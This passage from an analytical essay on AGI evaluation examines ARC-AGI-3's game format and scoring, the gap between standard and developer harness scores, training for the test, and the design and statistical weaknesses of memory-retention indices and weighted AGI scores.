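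Results from ARC Prize's yearly competitions are another reason for caution. A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with a score of 24%, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. The team had trained the model on artificial puzzles, and the model's parameters were also adjusted during the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner reached 91.25%, within five percentage points of GPT-6.2 Astra's score, though on a different set of secret puzzles. If a system entered in a puzzle competition can come so close, a high score doesn't show that a system learns well outside such puzzles.

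*ARC-AGI-3* also contrasts AI reasoning, which depends on how well training covered a subject, with human reasoning, which it describes as independent of knowledge of the subject. The contrast is overstated, because people's performance also depends heavily on what they know, as the chess and baseball experiments showed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

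The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and purposeful behaviour. They published 25 games and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public set is less useful.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. For each level, it is

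(human actions ÷ system's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels carry 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score.

If people need ten actions for each level, a system that completes the first three levels in ten actions each and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A system that finishes the game but takes 20 actions per level scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. The scoring therefore rewards learning from little experience, as Chollet's formula does, and can rank a system that gets stuck above one that finishes.

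Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so about half of those people would score below 100% on that level. A system that scores 100% does better than a typical member of the public.

A model also loses no points for how long it reasons between moves or how much money that takes. In the run that gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 99.9%, the 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. A test that scored by cost would rank people well ahead of the model.

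### How the setup changes the score

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. A model that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) then reported 30.2% in July, and scores had more than doubled by September.

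| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The November figures for the standard setup come from Mowshowitz's posts about the two models. The higher figures come from ARC Prize. It doesn't name the setup in its list of results, but Claude Fable 5.2 presumably scored 97.7% with Anthropic's own setup.

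In the standard setup, a model keeps any notes it wrote in its replies when it goes from one move to the next, but loses its hidden reasoning. In the developer's setup, it also keeps that reasoning, and it condenses a long history instead of cutting it off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two settings that were not enabled. With them enabled, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now reports both results.

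The setup used to test a model can affect its score more than how long the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup at maximum effort. TNW also acknowledges that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. The improvement from Sol to Astra in the standard setup was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

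The developer's setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people who play these games remember their reasoning between moves and don't have to rely on notes alone. The standard setup also tests whether a model can decide what to write down before it loses everything else. That skill is useful, but a model can lack it and still be good at working out the rules of a game.

### Better learning or training for the test

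The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of learning than those on ARC-AGI-2, because the secret games differ more from the public ones. In OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which it could not have done by trying moves at random.

Astra's notes also look like those of a player learning a game. It invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and plans. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write programs as it played. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, and later a model of the guards' patrols. It checked its predictions against what happened.

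But action counts measure only the experience a system gets during the game, while Chollet's formula also counts the knowledge it starts with. A developer could give a model such knowledge by training it on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. ARC Prize calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it did not report whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

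Preparing a system for the test clearly improves its score. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry, a small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58% on three secret games. In March 2026, leading general models scored below 1% on the full test. Faisal reports that the best competition entry had reached 72.56% by December 2026, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard setup, though the games and conditions were different.

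Preparation for particular games may not help with others. Researchers at Duke University built software around a model to help it play three public games. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

A new kind of test can show how far an ability extends. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% and 30.2% on the same tests. Some of GPT-5.6's drop came from the test setup. Even so, anyone who judged the models' general learning ability by ARC-AGI-2 would have expected much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3's games. The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 could be misleading in the same way, and only tests in another unfamiliar format would show whether they are.

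The most likely explanation is that models became much better at learning unfamiliar games within a session, though it is unclear how much training on similar games helped. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

No ARC-AGI test measures what a system remembers after the test ends. A model could score 100% and remember nothing about the games the next day. The results therefore belong under the reasoning domain of the AGI score and provide no evidence about long-term memory storage.

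### Recall, rules and procedures

The storage tests of Hendrycks and colleagues measure what ARC-AGI leaves out. The ten points are for three kinds of memory:

| Kind of memory | Points | What the system has to keep | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | 4 | Links such as names and faces (2), a user's rules (1), procedures (1) | Format a balance sheet to match the new standard discussed this week |
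| Meaningful | 3 | The gist of stories and films, and the context of events | Summarise the ending of the novel draft from yesterday |
| Verbatim | 3 | Exact sequences, sets and visual layouts | Repeat the grocery list |

To learn a user's rule, a system has to apply it consistently without a reminder, not only repeat it when asked. If a user says on Monday to write dates with the day before the month, the system should still do so on Thursday.

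A system can pass such a test without having stored anything from the lesson. It might already write dates with the day first, or know the accounting standard from training. Testers can prevent this by choosing rules that go against the system's habits and by inventing the procedures. They should also give the same request to a copy that never had the lesson. If that copy passes too, the test has measured static competence.

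Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, and have published no storage score for any model from 2026. To add one, graders would first have to decide whether to allow saved notes, since a model with frozen parameters might use them to earn most of the points for recall.

### Reynolds's index of durable learning

Reynolds's index gives partial credit for partial memory. A tester teaches the system some facts, procedures and concepts, and tests each one immediately. The tester then tests them again after 24, 72 and 168 hours, each time in a new session without tools or earlier conversations. For each item and delay, retention is

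later score ÷ score just after teaching,

with a maximum of 1. The index is the average over all items and delays.

Here is an invented example with three items:

| Item | Just after teaching | 24 hours | 72 hours | 168 hours | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Procedure | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Concept | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

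The three ratios for the fact are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.80. The index for the whole system is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.60. Reynolds suggests, as a rough guide, that people might keep 85% of such material after a day and 70% after a week, so this system would be somewhat worse than people.

The index excludes items that would show learning. Reynolds leaves out any item with a "baseline accuracy" below 0.1 or above 0.95. If baseline means the score before teaching, the lower limit removes everything the system doesn't know yet, which is what a tester would want to teach it. If it means the score just after teaching, the upper limit removes everything the system learned perfectly. A question about the name of a made-up botanist would be excluded on either reading, because the system can't know the name beforehand and can easily repeat it a minute later. Testing before and after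 teaching, and keeping the items on which the score rises, would solve this.

Calculations of retention should also account for the score before teaching. Suppose a system answers 50% of questions on a topic correctly before a lesson, 90% just after it and 50% a week later. It has lost everything the lesson added, but dividing the last score by the second gives a retention of 0.50 ÷ 0.90 = 0.56. Subtracting the first score from both gives the correct retention, 0 ÷ 0.40 = 0.

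Retention also doesn't measure how much a system learned. A system that goes from 0 to 0.20 and stays there has a retention of 1, while one that reaches 0.90 and falls to 0.72 has a retention of 0.80, although it knows far more. Retention can't exceed 1, so a system that kept improving after the lesson would score no higher than one that stayed the same.

Reynolds measures improvement separately, with an index of how errors fall over about five attempts with feedback. If the error rates are 80%, 60%, 40%, 50% and 20%, the overall reduction is (80 − 20) ÷ 80 = 0.75. The changes between attempts total 80 points, 10 of which were increases in error, so the index is 0.75 × (1 − 10/80) = 0.66.

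Some tests measure how much a system improves from feedback within a session, but the improvement may disappear when the session ends. In a better test of continual learning, the system would receive feedback on one set of problems and, a week later, attempt new problems of the same kind along with tasks it could do before the feedback.

Reynolds also recommends testing systems with their tools and then with those tools weakened or removed. He treats a loss of more than 30 points as a sign that the tools replace an ability the system lacks, and a loss of less than 20 as a sign that they extend one it has. GPT-6 Astra lost 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 without OpenAI's setup, so by this rule the setup replaced an ability it lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra lost just under 30 points, which falls between the two cutoffs. These cutoffs are too crude to determine whether a model can learn, especially when the "tool"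 is the model's access to its own earlier reasoning.

### How a heavy weight magnifies error

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists three main sources of uncertainty in scores for mental abilities: poor tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended ability, and randomness in the system's answers. Giving learning more weight increases the effect of uncertainty in the learning score on the total score.

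For random errors that are independent of each other, the typical error in a weighted total is

√(*w*₁²*e*₁² + *w*₂²*e*₂² + … + *w*₁₀²*e*₁₀²),

where each *w* is a domain's weight and each *e* is the typical error (the standard deviation) of its score. Suppose the error is 15 points for storage, which has few good tests, and three points for each of the other nine domains. The table compares equal weights with a scheme that gives storage 30% and splits the rest equally.

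| | Equal weights | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Error from the storage test | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Error from the other nine domains together | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Typical error in the total | 1.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Chance that a system truly five points ahead appears to be behind | 2% | 22% |

The last row assumes that both systems' scores have normally distributed errors of this size. Running the storage test four times and averaging the results would halve its error and reduce the typical error in the total from 4.6 to 2.4 points, but a grader would need four separate sets of lessons and delayed tests.

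Repeating a test doesn't correct the score if the test consistently measures the wrong thing. Suppose a system's true storage ability is 20, but it scores 90 because it can read its saved notes. The error adds 7 points to the total score if every ability has an equal weight of 10%, and 21 points if storage has a weight of 30%.

The choice of setup has a similar effect. If a definition measured reasoning only with ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would score 70.3 or 100 in that domain, depending on the setup. The difference would change its total by about three points if reasoning had 10% of the weight and by about nine if it had 30%.

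A heavier weight magnifies real differences as well as errors, so an unreliable test is not always a reason to give an ability less weight. Graders can adjust the score instead. Suppose systems average 40 for storage, one scores 80, and half of the variation in scores is random error. The best estimate of that system's true score is 60, halfway between 80 and the average. If storage has a weight of 30%, the adjusted score contributes 18 points to the total instead of 24. This adjustment corrects only for random error, so if saved notes inflate every system's score, graders need a different test.
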